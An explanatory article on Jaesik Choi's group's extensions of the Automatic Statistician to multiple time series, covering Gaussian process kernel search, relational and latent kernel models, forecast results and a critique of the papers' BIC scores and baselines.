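# Jaesik Choi's research on automatic statistician models for time series

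## How the Automatic Statistician models a single time series

The Automatic Statistician, a research project begun at the University of Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), aims to automate a statistician's work of choosing a model for a set of data and writing a report that explains the model in ordinary English. Its regression system works on one time series at a time. A time series is a quantity recorded at successive dates, such as a share price or a monthly count of airline passengers. Jaesik Choi, a South Korean computer scientist, and two students, Yunseong Hwang and Anh Tong, extended the system to work on several series at once.

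Hwang, Tong and Choi (2016) extended the Automatic Statistician to multiple time series in *Automatic Construction of Nonparametric Relational Regression Models for Multiple Time Series*. Choi taught at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) from 2013 to 2019 and has been at KAIST, in Daejeon and Seongnam, since then. Tong completed a doctorate under Choi in February 2021, according to UNIST, and now teaches at Korea University. None of the project's founders co-authored the paper, but on the page for their software, *Relational Automatic Statistician*, Hwang, Tong and Choi credit the original system and link to its source. Because the extension builds directly on the founders' method and code, the single-series system is described first.

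### Gaussian processes and kernels

The Automatic Statistician models a time series, such as 129 daily closing prices, with a Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of dates follow a joint normal distribution. It assumes much less about the shape of the curve than a straight-line fit does. A GP is defined by its mean function, μ(x) = E[f(x)], and its kernel, k(x, x′) = Cov(f(x), f(x′)), which sets how strongly the values at two dates vary together. The Automatic Statistician takes the mean to be zero, because a kernel can account for an unknown mean, so only the kernel has to be modelled.

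The choice of kernel determines what a GP's forecast looks like beyond the data. Take a kernel under which every value has variance 1 and the correlation between two dates is exp(−d²/200), where d is the number of days between them. The correlation is 0.88 at five days and 0.01 at thirty. If the curve stands at 1 today, the GP predicts 0.88 in five days, with a variance of 0.22. In thirty days it predicts roughly zero, with a variance of almost 1, because today's value gives almost no information about the value that far ahead. A periodic kernel with a thirty-day period would instead predict that the curve returns to 1 in thirty days.

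The same machinery gives a measure of fit. For a series y of n values, the kernel fills an n × n matrix K with one covariance for each pair of dates, and the log likelihood of the data is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term is high when the kernel fits the data well. The second term penalises kernels that spread their probability over many different curves.

Experts used to pick kernels by hand. Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, called the choice "a black art" and proposed a search to automate it. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, turned that search into a full system, Automatic Bayesian Covariance Discovery (ABCD), which also writes the report.

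### Five base kernels and four ways to combine them

ABCD builds every kernel from five simple ones. *Discovering Latent Covariance Structures for Multiple Time Series* (Tong and Choi, 2019) lists the same five in an appendix.

| Base kernel | Curves it produces | k(x, x′) |
|---|---|---|
| White noise (WN) | uncorrelated noise | σ² if x = x′, otherwise 0 |
| Constant (C) | flat lines | σ² |
| Linear (LIN) | straight lines | σ²(x − ℓ)(x′ − ℓ) |
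| Squared exponential (SE) | smooth curves | σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²) |
| Periodic (PER) | repeating curves | σ² [exp(cos(2π(x − x′)/p)/ℓ²) − I₀(1/ℓ²)] / [exp(1/ℓ²) − I₀(1/ℓ²)] |

Here σ² sets the size of the variation and p is the period. The parameter ℓ is a length scale in SE and PER (a shorter one gives a wigglier curve), while in LIN it is the date at which the line crosses zero. I₀ is a modified Bessel function, used in the periodic kernel to subtract the average over one cycle so that a periodic component contains no hidden constant. With constants left in, the product of a periodic and a linear kernel would expand into four different functions, too many to describe briefly. Lloyd and colleagues dropped another popular kernel, the rational quadratic, for a similar reason, since it could capture both a medium-term trend and short-term wobble in one component.

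Adding two kernels adds two independent curves, so LIN + SE gives a smooth curve that varies around a straight trend. Duvenaud and colleagues compare addition to OR and multiplication to AND, because two dates count as similar under a sum if either kernel has a high value there, but under a product only if both do. PER alone gives a curve that repeats exactly, while SE × PER gives one that repeats approximately, since cycles far apart no longer have to match. Multiplying by LIN makes the amplitude grow linearly with distance from some date, so WN × LIN gives noise that grows in this way. Multiplying two linear kernels gives quadratic curves, according to *The Kernel Cookbook*, a short online guide.

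The product of two valid kernels is always a valid kernel. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) explain in a footnote to *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that the product of two GP functions is not generally a GP, though some GP does have the product kernel. For example, the product of two independent normal variables is not normal, because its distribution is concentrated near zero and has heavy tails. Hwang, Tong and Choi (2015) incorrectly state in *The Automatic Statistician*, a preprint of the 2016 paper, that the product of two GP functions is a GP. The error is harmless in practice because the search multiplies only kernels, not functions.

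The remaining two operations deal with dates at which the pattern changes. A change point uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ(x) = ½(1 + tanh((ℓ − x)/s)), which is close to 1 before the date ℓ and close to 0 after it, with s setting how gradual the switch is:

CP(k₁, k₂) = σ(x) k₁(x, x′) σ(x′) + (1 − σ(x)) k₂(x, x′) (1 − σ(x′)).

The first kernel applies before ℓ and the second applies afterwards. A change window (CW) replaces σ(x) with a product of two sigmoids, one rising and one falling, so that k₁ applies between two dates and k₂ outside them. This lets a model represent a temporary change, such as different behaviour between September and October.

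### The search

These rules generate infinitely many kernels. Choi's group calls the search for a good one compositional kernel learning (CKL). In ABCD, the search works as follows.

1. Start with WN alone, which treats the whole series as noise.
2. Expand the current kernel in every way the grammar allows: add a base kernel to any part of it, multiply any part by a base kernel, swap one base kernel for another, or insert a change point or change window.
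3. Fit the parameters of each candidate by conjugate gradients, a standard hill-climbing method, starting the new parameters from ten random settings.
4. Score each fitted candidate by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest score and return to step 2, to a depth of ten rounds.

A typical run might go from WN to WN + SE, and then to WN + SE × LIN. The number of candidates rises quickly because "any part" includes any group of terms in a sum, and a sum of three terms has seven such groups. For example, if the current kernel is K₁ + K₂ + K₃, the search can multiply just K₁ and K₃ by a base kernel B, giving K₂ + (K₁ + K₃) × B.

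The procedure resembles the work of a human modeller, who fits a trend, looks at what is left over, notices a cycle and adds it. The search keeps only one candidate each round, so, like the human, it can discard a structure that would have proved useful two steps later. Duvenaud and colleagues note that with periodic data the optimiser often gets stuck at multiples of the true period, so they start the inherited parameters from their previous values. Lloyd and colleagues later added moves that delete parts of a kernel, which they admitted were "currently not rigorously justified".

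The score in step 4 is

BIC = −2 log p(D | M) + |M| log n,

where p(D | M) is the likelihood of the data D under the fitted model M, |M| is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. Lower is better. Hwang and colleagues give the figures for General Electric's share price over 129 trading days in 2001. The kernel that CKL chose has 7 parameters and a negative log likelihood of 116.36, so

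BIC = 2 × 116.36 + 7 × log 129 = 232.72 + 34.02 = 266.74,

or 266.75 in their table, which evidently uses unrounded inputs. Each parameter costs log 129, about 4.86 points. Adding another SE term, with its two parameters, is worthwhile only if it lowers the negative log likelihood by more than 4.86. Without some such penalty the search runs wild: Lloyd and colleagues tried the bare likelihood as the criterion and saw overfitting.

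### From a kernel to separate patterns

The winning kernel may be a tangle of nested brackets, but ordinary algebra undoes it. Take SE × (LIN + PER). Multiplying out gives

SE × (LIN + PER) = SE × LIN + SE × PER.

A sum of kernels corresponds to a sum of independent functions, so each term describes a separate pattern. The first is a smooth function whose amplitude varies linearly, and the second is an approximately periodic function. A few more rules simplify the result. For example, multiplying two SE kernels gives another SE kernel, and multiplying WN by SE or PER still gives noise. Every kernel in the grammar reduces in this way to a sum of products, and ABCD has a stock phrase for each factor in a product.

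The system can also draw each pattern separately. If f = f₁ + f₂, where the two parts have zero means and covariance matrices K₁ and K₂, then the best estimate of f₁ given f is K₁(K₁ + K₂)⁻¹f. The system uses this formula to split a single line on a chart into a trend, a yearly cycle and a remainder. In *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017), Kim and Teh describe ABCD as two algorithms, one that searches for a kernel and one that translates the result into language.

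### How well it worked

Duvenaud and colleagues first checked whether the search could recover known kernels. They drew 300 points from each of seven kernels and added noise. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the search found all the relevant structure in every case but one. At a ratio of 0.1, it chose very simple kernels or found no structure, which is appropriate for such noisy data. On the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, it found a long-term trend, an annual cycle and medium-term deviations, the same components that Rasmussen and Williams had combined by hand. On airline passenger numbers, it forecast better than simpler kernels whether it trained on the first 10% of the data or the first 90%.

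The gains were much smaller on five data sets with several input variables. The search had the lowest mean squared error on all five, "although not substantially", in the authors' words. Its error was 0.087 on a concrete data set, against 0.089 for the runner-up, and 0.082 on a housing data set, against 0.092. This first version also had no change points, so it could not compactly describe solar irradiance since 1610. The Sun's output was almost flat from 1645 to 1715, a period called the Maunder minimum, and no kernel in the grammar could switch the solar cycle off and on.

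Adding change windows let ABCD fit components that apply only inside or outside a given interval. Lloyd and colleagues report eight components for the solar series, including a constant that applies from 1643 until 1716 and a 10.8-year cycle that applies only outside those years. The first four components account for 92.3% of the variation. For the airline series, the system selected LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN, which describes a rising line, a yearly cycle that grows over time, a smooth deviation, and noise that also grows over time. The first two components account for 98.5% of the variation.

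They tested forecasts on 13 real series, training on the first 90% of each and predicting the rest. For each series they divided every method's root mean square error (RMSE) by that of the best method, so the best method scores 1. The median for ABCD works out at 1.07, against 1.54 for spectral mixture kernels (flexible kernels with many parameters that are hard to put into words) and 3.19 for linear regression. ABCD's results were good but uneven. It came first or tied for first on five series, but its error was more than twice the best on four others, and linear regression won on one of those four. A variant of the search that favours kernels with fewer separate terms, and so shorter reports, had a median of 1.45, which gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by making the reports more readable. The comparison left out autoregressive and moving-average models, which predict a series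 from its own past values and are among the most common forecasting tools, so it does not show that ABCD beats the methods a working forecaster would use.

### What one series can hide

Hwang and colleagues, in Choi's group, had a different complaint. They argue that a kernel learned from one series is often too uninformative to yield a distinctive description. Their main example is the General Electric series from the BIC calculation above, which runs from late May to late December 2001. The price fell steeply after the attacks of 11 September and then recovered. A person who knows the date would see the drop as an event, but CKL fitted it with a rapidly varying SE kernel, as if it were ordinary fluctuation. Hwang and colleagues report that CKL did the same for most of the other stocks they tried.

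The BIC penalty may explain why. A change window adds at least three parameters, two for its dates and one for the level inside it, and with 129 data points, three parameters increase the penalty by nearly 15 points. A short-range SE kernel already in the model can follow the drop with no added penalty. Leaving out the window is therefore a defensible choice given only one price history. But most of the other large American companies in the sample fell in the same week, and a search that models one series at a time can't use that fact. The same thing happened with four emerging-market currencies. Autumn 2015 was turbulent for all of them, but ABCD, run on each separately, found a change point only in the Indonesian rupiah.

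## Finding one pattern shared by several series

Searching nine share prices together gives far more reason to treat one bad week as special than searching a single price does. Hwang and colleagues built two methods on this idea and published them at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2016. In relational kernel learning (RKL), every series has the same kernel, up to a scale and an offset. Semi-relational kernel learning (SRKL) also gives each series its own kernel to capture what the shared one misses. Tong's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Model Discovery Relational Learning and Scalable Inference* (2021), identifies SRKL as Tong's part of the work.

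### One kernel for all

RKL gives series j the kernel

kⱼ(x, x′) = bⱼ² + vⱼ² k(x, x′),

where k is the same for every series. The scale vⱼ allows for some prices swinging more than others, and the offset bⱼ lets each series sit at its own level. The search runs as before, from white noise upwards, except that the program fits each candidate k to all the series at once. It does so by maximising the summed log likelihood

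log p(D | k) = Σⱼ log p(dⱼ | k, bⱼ, vⱼ),

where dⱼ is the j-th series. BIC then picks one winner for the whole group.

Pooling stocks can justify a change window for a shared drop that is too small to justify one in any single price history. When the program models one stock on its own, a window with three parameters adds nearly 15 points to the BIC penalty. In RKL, six stocks share one window, which adds 3 × log 774 = 20.0 points in total, or 3.3 per stock. When Hwang and colleagues ran RKL on General Electric, Microsoft and Exxon Mobil together, it placed a constant kernel in a window around the fall and recovery after 11 September, which the single-series search had failed to do.

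The log likelihoods add up because RKL treats the series as independent once the kernel is fixed. A single covariance matrix for all six stocks would have six 129 × 129 blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. So under the model, Microsoft's fall on a given day doesn't help predict General Electric's price that day. The stocks share a kind of variation and the dates when it changes, but not its direction. A constant kernel inside a window shifts each series by an independent random amount with mean zero, so under the model General Electric, Microsoft and Exxon Mobil are as likely to jump while the other three fall as all six are to fall together.

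In their abstract, Hwang and colleagues describe finding "common, shared causes of changes", which is too strong a claim. Changes on the same dates are some evidence of a common cause. There clearly was one in September 2001, but we know that from news reports, not from the kernel.

Other models, multiple-output GPs, do represent correlations between series, but their full covariance matrix is large. The time needed to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of points, so one matrix with 774 rows takes about 36 times as much computation as six matrices with 129 rows each, and a kernel search has to repeat that computation for every candidate. Existing multiple-output methods keep the computation manageable by fixing a simple kernel in advance. RKL instead leaves out the correlations so that it can search for a rich kernel.

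Hwang and colleagues also tested whether using more series improves parameter estimates. They generated 20 artificial data sets from one known kernel, then re-estimated its parameters from 1 data set, from 2, and so on up to all 20, ten times for each number. The error shrank as they added data sets. The test was easy because the kernel's structure was given and the optimiser started from the true parameter values.

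### A second kernel for each series

Real series rarely match up to scale and offset. Tong argues that RKL's assumption is often too strong and that the model underfits as a result. SRKL therefore adds a private kernel hⱼ:

kⱼ(x, x′) = bⱼ² + vⱼ² k(x, x′) + hⱼ(x, x′).

Ideally the program would search for the private kernels in the same way as for the shared one. But with n candidates at each step and M series, it would have to consider every combination of one shared and M private kernels, which makes n^(M+1) possibilities. For nine stocks and only 50 candidates, that is about 10¹⁷. SRKL instead searches only for the shared kernel and gives every series a spectral mixture kernel with a fixed form:

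h(τ) = Σ_q w_q exp(−2π²τ²s_q) cos(2πμ_qτ),

where τ = x − x′ is the gap between two dates. Each term describes a wave with frequency μ_q and strength w_q, and s_q sets how quickly the correlation between successive cycles fades. With enough terms, the sum can approximate almost any kernel that depends only on the gap between dates. SRKL uses ten terms, so each series gets 30 extra parameters.

The program fits the shared and private kernels together, but it compares candidates by the BIC of the shared kernel alone. Otherwise, a private kernel with 30 parameters could hide the faults of a poor shared kernel. Early in the search, the shared kernel is crude, so the private kernels account for much of the variation in the series. As the shared kernel improves, they account only for the variation it doesn't capture.

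The search can go too deep. In a good run, the negative log likelihood falls at each level for both the shared kernel alone and the full kernel. In a bad run that Tong plots, it keeps falling for the shared kernel after the third level but starts to rise for the full kernel. Tong calls this overfitting, though the term normally means that a model fits its training data better and new data worse, and here the fit to the training data itself gets worse.

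### The forecasts

Hwang and colleagues tested both methods against CKL, the single-series search, on three groups of series:

- **Stocks:** 129 daily closing prices from 29 May to 25 December 2001 for General Electric, Microsoft, Exxon Mobil, Pfizer, Citigroup, Walmart, Intel, BP and AIG. The test period was the next 14 days.
- **Housing:** 120 monthly values of a house price index, from 2004 to 2013, for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Phoenix, San Diego and San Francisco. The test period was the next 13 months.
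- **Currencies:** 132 daily dollar exchange rates from 28 June to 30 December 2015 for the South African rand, Indonesian rupiah, Malaysian ringgit and Russian rouble. The test period was the next 13 days.

They tested on groups of three, six and nine stocks, groups of two, four and six cities, and one group of currencies, for seven settings in total. The table gives the RMSE of the forecasts, summed over the series in each setting.

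| Setting | CKL | RKL | SRKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stocks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 6 stocks | 3.69 | 5.75 | 1.22 |
| 9 stocks | 8.35 | 9.77 | 4.85 |
| 2 cities | 6.58 | 2.75 | 3.12 |
| 4 cities | 5.84 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| 6 cities | 7.96 | 5.33 | 3.10 |
| 4 currencies | 330.00 | 282.24 | 201.56 |

SRKL beats CKL in all seven settings, by only 5% on the group of three stocks but by 39% to 67% in the other settings. RKL beats CKL on housing and currencies but loses to it on all three groups of stocks. RKL's description of September is most impressive on the stocks, yet its forecasts there are the worst of the three. A window that closes in the autumn is little help in predicting prices in January, and forcing Walmart and Intel to share every other feature of their kernels may well make the forecasts worse.

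The seven settings amount to fewer than seven independent tests, because the smaller groups are subsets of the larger ones. The currency errors are almost certainly in raw units, since an RMSE of 330 would be absurdly large for normalised rates. In 2015 a dollar bought more than 13,000 rupiah but only about 4 ringgit, so the currency row would then reflect little except the rupiah, and SRKL would have cut the error on that one currency from roughly 2.4% of its value to 1.5%. Citigroup may similarly dominate the stock results. Its negative log likelihood under CKL is 424, while the other five of the top six stocks range from 63 to 150, which suggests that its prices were on a larger scale.

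In the currency data, SRKL's shared kernel contains a window for the autumn turmoil, which CKL had detected only in the rupiah. The model dated the window to 26 September to 9 October 2015, according to ICML's record of the authors' replies. Hwang, Tong and Choi used their own knowledge of events that autumn to connect the window with a US Federal Reserve announcement about interest rates and a fall in China's foreign exchange reserves.

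### Checking the BIC scores

RKL has a lower BIC than CKL in five of the seven settings, and Hwang, Tong and Choi present this as its main advantage. The printed figures overstate it. BIC should use the natural logarithm, as it does for General Electric in the earlier example. For six stocks RKL has 18 parameters and a negative log likelihood of 1007.09, and the printed score is 2066.18. That number comes from a base-10 logarithm:

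2 × 1007.09 + 18 × log₁₀ 774 = 2014.18 + 18 × 2.889 = 2066.18.

With the natural logarithm the score is

2 × 1007.09 + 18 × ln 774 = 2014.18 + 18 × 6.652 = 2133.91.

The same thing happened in all six stock and housing settings. SRKL's scores and at least four of CKL's six use natural logarithms. The last column below gives RKL's corrected scores.

| Setting | CKL | RKL, as printed | RKL, natural logarithm |
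|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stocks | 750.65 | 665.09 | 719 |
| 6 stocks | 2219.71 | 2066.18 | 2134 |
| 9 stocks | 3985.03 | 3626.00 | 3754 |
| 2 cities | 634.00 | 634.76 | 669 |
| 4 cities | 1424.18 | 1221.88 | 1285 |
| 6 cities | 2100.62 | 1876.47 | 1999 |

With the corrected scores, RKL still wins the same five comparisons, but by smaller margins, and its near tie on two cities becomes a clear loss. Tong reprinted the uncorrected scores in 2021. If the search itself used the base-10 penalty, it also added new structure to RKL's kernels too readily, because the penalty for each parameter was less than half of what it should have been.

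CKL's total for six stocks also favours RKL because it penalizes each of CKL's 49 parameters by ln 774, although each parameter describes only one stock's 129 prices. The sum of the six stocks' own BIC scores, which uses a penalty of ln 129, is 2131.93, two points better than RKL's corrected score. For six cities the sum is 1991.31, eight points better than RKL's. Some of RKL's parameters also belong to a single series, and applying the smaller penalty to those would lower its score by between 11 and 22 points, depending on whether each series has one or two of them. RKL therefore probably still leads on six stocks, but by about 9 to 20 points instead of the 154 in the printed table.

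The currency scores have a different fault, which is that CKL's penalty for parameters is too small. Subtracting twice its negative log likelihood (578.35) from its printed BIC (1165.82) leaves a penalty of 9.12 for four separate kernels, less than two parameters would add. With eight parameters per kernel, about the average for the six stocks, CKL's BIC would be 1313, worse than RKL's 1291.77, so its apparent win on the currencies means very little.

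SRKL has by far the worst BIC in every setting, mostly because it has so many parameters (204 for six stocks, against RKL's 18). It is harder to explain why its negative log likelihood on housing data from four cities is 1249.82, more than twice RKL's 586.81. Hwang, Tong and Choi attribute this to the term ½ log|K|, which penalises complex kernels. But one of their reviewers pointed out that RKL is a special case of SRKL. Setting the strengths w_q to zero removes the private kernels and their penalty, so with the same shared kernel SRKL should never fit the training data worse than RKL. More likely, the optimiser failed to find good values for the 134 parameters, or the search settled on a worse shared kernel. SRKL still forecast those four cities better than either of the other methods, which is a reason not to give its likelihoods too much weight.

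### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer of Hwang and colleagues complained that the experiments used a single split between training and test data for each data set and gave no error bars, so nobody could tell whether the differences were statistically significant. In the record that ICML published, the authors replied with results for individual series. SRKL had a lower RMSE than CKL on 16 of the 19 series, and the average reduction was 40.1%. These results partly answer the worry about scale, because the rupiah is only one of the 19 series, but they do less to establish significance. If the two methods were equally good and the series independent, SRKL would win on 16 or more about 0.2% of the time. However, the 19 forecasts cover only three periods, and series within the same period tend to move together, so they provide much less evidence than 19 separate trials would. Repeating the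 test from many starting dates would have shown whether the difference was significant. The authors promised error bars in the revised version, but the table in Tong's thesis has none.

The same reviewer objected that the spectral mixture kernel reduces readability, which was the purpose of the Automatic Statistician. A sum of ten fading waves has no short description in English. The authors agreed, but replied that late in the search the readable shared kernel explains most of the data and the private kernels fit only what remains. That may be true, but they gave no figures for how much of the variation each part explains, although they could have calculated them with the formula for splitting a series into components. Three years later, Tong and Choi also wrote that the spectral mixture kernel prevents the 2016 system from producing interpretable models.

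Another reviewer, who liked the paper, asked for a comparison with a standard method, such as a GP with a plain SE kernel or an ARMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. The authors answered that the original Automatic Statistician had already outperformed several established methods, including spectral mixture kernels. But Lloyd and colleagues had shown this on 13 other series, and they had also left out ARMA models.

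The most useful missing baseline is a spectral mixture kernel on its own, fitted separately to each series. Unlike CKL, SRKL shares a kernel across series and adds 30 flexible parameters for each one, so the experiments don't show which change improves the forecasts. RKL shares a kernel without the extra parameters. It beats CKL on housing, which suggests that sharing helps there, but loses on stocks, which suggests that SRKL's gain there depends on the private kernels. Lloyd and colleagues earlier found that spectral mixture kernels did worse than CKL, which is some evidence that flexibility alone isn't enough. Running the missing baseline on the same 19 series would have been easy and would have given much stronger evidence.

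The reviewer who wanted a standard method also suggested letting the private kernels multiply the shared one as well as add to it, which might capture patterns such as exponential growth in some periods. The authors said they had tried other kernels, including a change window that confines the shared structure to a particular period, but that the search didn't always select them.

Neither RKL nor SRKL can select which series to analyze together. Hwang, Tong and Choi picked groups affected by the same upheaval, whether the attacks of 2001, the American housing crash or the currency turmoil of 2015, and Tong concedes that assembling such data takes a lot of care. If six of nine stocks fall in the same week and three don't, RKL must still give all nine the same window or none. SRKL can reduce the mismatch with its private kernels, but it can't leave the three stocks out.

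## Deciding which series share which patterns

RKL and SRKL fit one shared kernel to every series they receive, even when the series have little in common. Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Heterogeneous Relational Kernel Learning*, tested both methods on 60 series they had generated, ten each of six kinds: sine waves, straight lines, sine waves with a linear trend, random noise, step functions and sinc functions (a central peak with ripples that die away on either side). Both methods chose PER × SE + LIN for all 60. That kernel describes a straight line plus a cycle whose shape changes smoothly, which suits the ten sine waves with a trend but not most of the other fifty.

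Nguyen and Raff's extension groups the series before choosing kernels. RKL's search already computes a BIC score for every pair of series and candidate kernel, but it uses the scores only to pick one kernel for all the series. Nguyen and Raff keep the scores in a table with a row for each of the 60 series and a column for each of the 87 candidates. If two series have the same structure, each kernel should fit both about equally well, so their rows should look alike. A clustering algorithm groups similar rows, and the program then picks the best kernel for each group. The clustering added only 0.07% to the running time.

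Nguyen and Raff scored the groupings by V-measure, which is 1 when the groups match the six true kinds exactly. Their method scored 0.836. Dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to line up two series, scored 0.553, the best of three established methods. The test favours the new method, because they defined the six kinds by structure. On nine series of Google search volumes, dynamic time warping recovered the four intended groups perfectly, while their method scored 0.821. On 15 records of people walking, including three they had corrupted by setting parts to zero, their method separated the corrupted records perfectly and dynamic time warping scored 0.287.

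The method can group series well and still describe them inaccurately. It separated the random noise from all but one very noisy sine wave, but gave that group the same kernel as the sine waves, PER × PER + SE × PER. A report based on that kernel would describe the noise as periodic. The base kernels were SE, LIN and PER, so no candidate kernel represented pure noise.

Grouping also limits each series to one group. The method found five groups instead of six, mainly because it put most of the trending sine waves in the same group as the straight lines. Those series share a trend with the lines and a cycle with the other sine waves, but assigning them to one group can't show both.

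### A table of shared components

Two months earlier, at ICML 2019, Tong and Choi had published a model that can record both. Their latent kernel model (LKM) has a set of component kernels, C₁ to C_K, and a table Z of zeros and ones, with a row for each series and a column for each component. The entry zₙₖ is 1 if series n uses component k. The covariance matrix of series n is the sum of its components plus noise:

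Dₙ = Σₖ zₙₖ Cₖ + σₙ² I,

where σₙ² is the variance of the noise in series n and I is the identity matrix.

Their main example uses 157 weekly values, from July 2015 to July 2018, for each of four series: the gold price, the crude oil price, the NASDAQ index of American shares and an index of the dollar's value. Tong and Choi print three findings from the program's report. All four series share a periodic component whose amplitude grows linearly away from April 2017. Gold, oil and the dollar share a smooth component with a length scale of 2.7 weeks. NASDAQ alone has a linear component. In Z, these findings look like this:

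| Series | Periodic (PER × LIN) | Smooth (SE) | Linear (LIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oil | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NASDAQ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dollar | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the table, gold has the kernel PER × LIN + SE plus noise, and NASDAQ has PER × LIN + LIN plus noise. Gold, oil and the dollar look identical in the columns shown here, which are only some of the full set. A separate comparison of oil with the dollar lists two more shared components, a one-year cycle and a smooth function with a length scale of 3.3 months.

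If every entry of Z were 1, all the series would have the same kernel, as in RKL, and if each column contained a single 1, each series would have its own kernel, as in ABCD. LKM can learn any pattern of sharing between these extremes. Unlike RKL, it has no scale parameter for each series, so the series must be in comparable units to share a component sensibly.

Two series that share a component have the same kernel for it, but their curves can differ. To show this, Tong and Choi sampled two different curves from one periodic GP and gave LKM two periodic kernels to choose from. LKM assigned both curves to the same kernel and left the other unused. They also point out that oil and the dollar often move in opposite directions, which is visible in the plots of their shared components. But no parameter in the model measures this, because LKM, like RKL, treats the series as independent given their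 kernels.

The evidence that gold, oil, shares and the dollar all share a component with a 1.4-year cycle is weak. Three years of data contain barely two cycles, and the pattern repeats only once, upside down. The component has the kernel PER × LIN, so it is a periodic function multiplied by a straight line. Here the line crosses zero in April 2017, which inverts the pattern after that date.

### A prior that favours sharing

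To learn Z, the model needs a prior, which gives each possible table a probability before the data are taken into account. Tong and Choi use the Indian buffet process, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani, one of the Automatic Statistician's founders, introduced in 2005. The name comes from an analogy in which customers (the series) choose dishes (the components) from an endless buffet. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. The n-th customer takes each dish that m earlier customers chose with probability m/n, and then adds α/n new dishes on average. Popular dishes tend to attract more customers, so the prior favours components that several series share.

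Take four series and α = 2. Each series uses two components on average, which makes eight ones in the table. The expected number of different components is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 4.2,

so each component serves about two series. The prior sets no upper limit on the number of components, but it ensures that only finitely many columns contain a 1. Every Dₙ is then a finite sum, which is how Tong and Choi prove that the likelihood is well defined.

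### Learning the table without trying every row

For a known Z, the likelihood is a product of one GP likelihood per series, as in RKL, with Dₙ as the covariance matrix. But Z is unknown, so the program uses variational inference: it stores a probability νₙₖ that each entry is 1 and adjusts these probabilities to approximate the posterior distribution. For each series, it needs the average log likelihood over every possible row of Z. With K components there are 2^K possible rows, more than a million for twenty components, and each requires inverting a different matrix.

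Tong and Choi avoid this by replacing each zero or one with a number in between. Their formula simplifies to

z̃ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[log(ν/(1 − ν)) + g₁ − g₂]/λ)),

where g₁ and g₂ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution and λ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that ν = 0.8 and the two draws happen to be equal. Then z̃ is 0.8 at a temperature of 1, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.999999 at 0.1. At low temperatures, almost every draw is close to 0 or 1, so the relaxed table behaves much like the real one.

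The program draws several relaxed rows, computes the log likelihood for each and takes the average. It inverts one matrix per draw instead of 2^K matrices. Because z̃ changes smoothly with ν, the program can improve the probabilities by following the gradient, which is impossible with a strict on-off switch. However, gradient methods can settle on a table that is good but not the best. Tong calls the prior over Z "the bottleneck of our model" and notes that learning Z isn't guaranteed to reach a global optimum.

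### Expanding one component at a time

The components themselves come from a search that Tong and Choi call partial set expansion:

1. Take one component from the current set.
2. Expand it using the grammar, and split any resulting sum into separate components.
3. Put the new components in place of the old one, then learn Z and the kernel parameters again.
4. Keep the new set if BIC improves. Otherwise, go back to the previous set.
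5. Repeat with the next component.

For example, starting from {LIN, PER, SE}, the program can multiply LIN by SE and later PER by SE to get {LIN × SE, PER × SE, SE}. CKL can reach the same structure in one step, from LIN + PER + SE to (LIN + PER) × SE + SE. In LKM, each change has to improve BIC on its own, so the program would miss a pair of changes that helps only in combination.

Tong and Choi emphasise that their method covers far more kernels than CKL, because each series can use any subset of the components. With ten components and four series, there are 2⁴⁰ possible tables, or about a trillion. The program relies on the relaxed optimisation to find a good table instead of comparing them one by one.

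The grammar that Tong and Choi print for LKM includes addition and multiplication but not the change windows of the 2016 system. LKM therefore can't describe a brief shock such as the one in September 2001, although a column of Z would be a natural way to record which stocks it affected. Choi's group studied changes over time separately, in a paper by Jiyeon Han and colleagues at the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) on detecting when a GP's covariance structure changes.

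### LKM's forecasts

Tong and Choi compared LKM with ABCD, the 2016 system, and four multiple-output GPs. They trained each method on the first 90% of the data, forecast the remaining 10%, and averaged the results of five runs. The 2016 system is evidently SRKL, because its errors nearly match those Hwang and colleagues reported for SRKL. The table gives the RMSE. For the four multiple-output GPs, it shows only the lowest error in each row.

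| Data | ABCD | SRKL | Best multiple-output GP | LKM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 stocks | 8.37 | 4.88 | 5.48 | 4.58 |
| 6 cities | 7.98 | 3.17 | 8.15 | 4.37 |
| 4 currencies | 325.58 | 208.32 | 174.71 | 133.00 |
| Gold, oil, NASDAQ, dollar | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

LKM has the lowest error on three of the four groups. It beats SRKL by 6% on stocks and by 36% on currencies, though the currency figure is probably due almost entirely to the rupiah. On housing, its error is 38% higher than SRKL's. All six cities went through the same boom and crash, so it is reasonable to assume they share a kernel, and LKM may gain little from being able to drop that assumption.

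The last row is the best test of the idea, since those four series have no obvious common pattern. SRKL forecast them worse than ABCD, which models each series separately, so the shared kernel seems to have hurt the forecasts. LKM did better than both, but its lead over the best multiple-output GP is small compared with the variation between runs, which was ±0.07 for LKM and ±0.18 for the other model.

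Tong and Choi also report the mean negative log probability of the actual values, a measure that penalizes overconfident forecasts, with lower scores being better. LKM scores best on stocks and, narrowly, on housing, and nearly ties with SRKL on currencies (3.61 against 3.62). On the mixed group it scores 1.90, much worse than the 1.43 of the linear model of coregionalization, a multiple-output GP that models each series as a weighted sum of shared curves.

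The five runs provide the error bars that a reviewer of the 2016 paper had asked for. But every run used the same training and test periods, so the bars measure only how much the fitting varies, not how the methods would do in another year.

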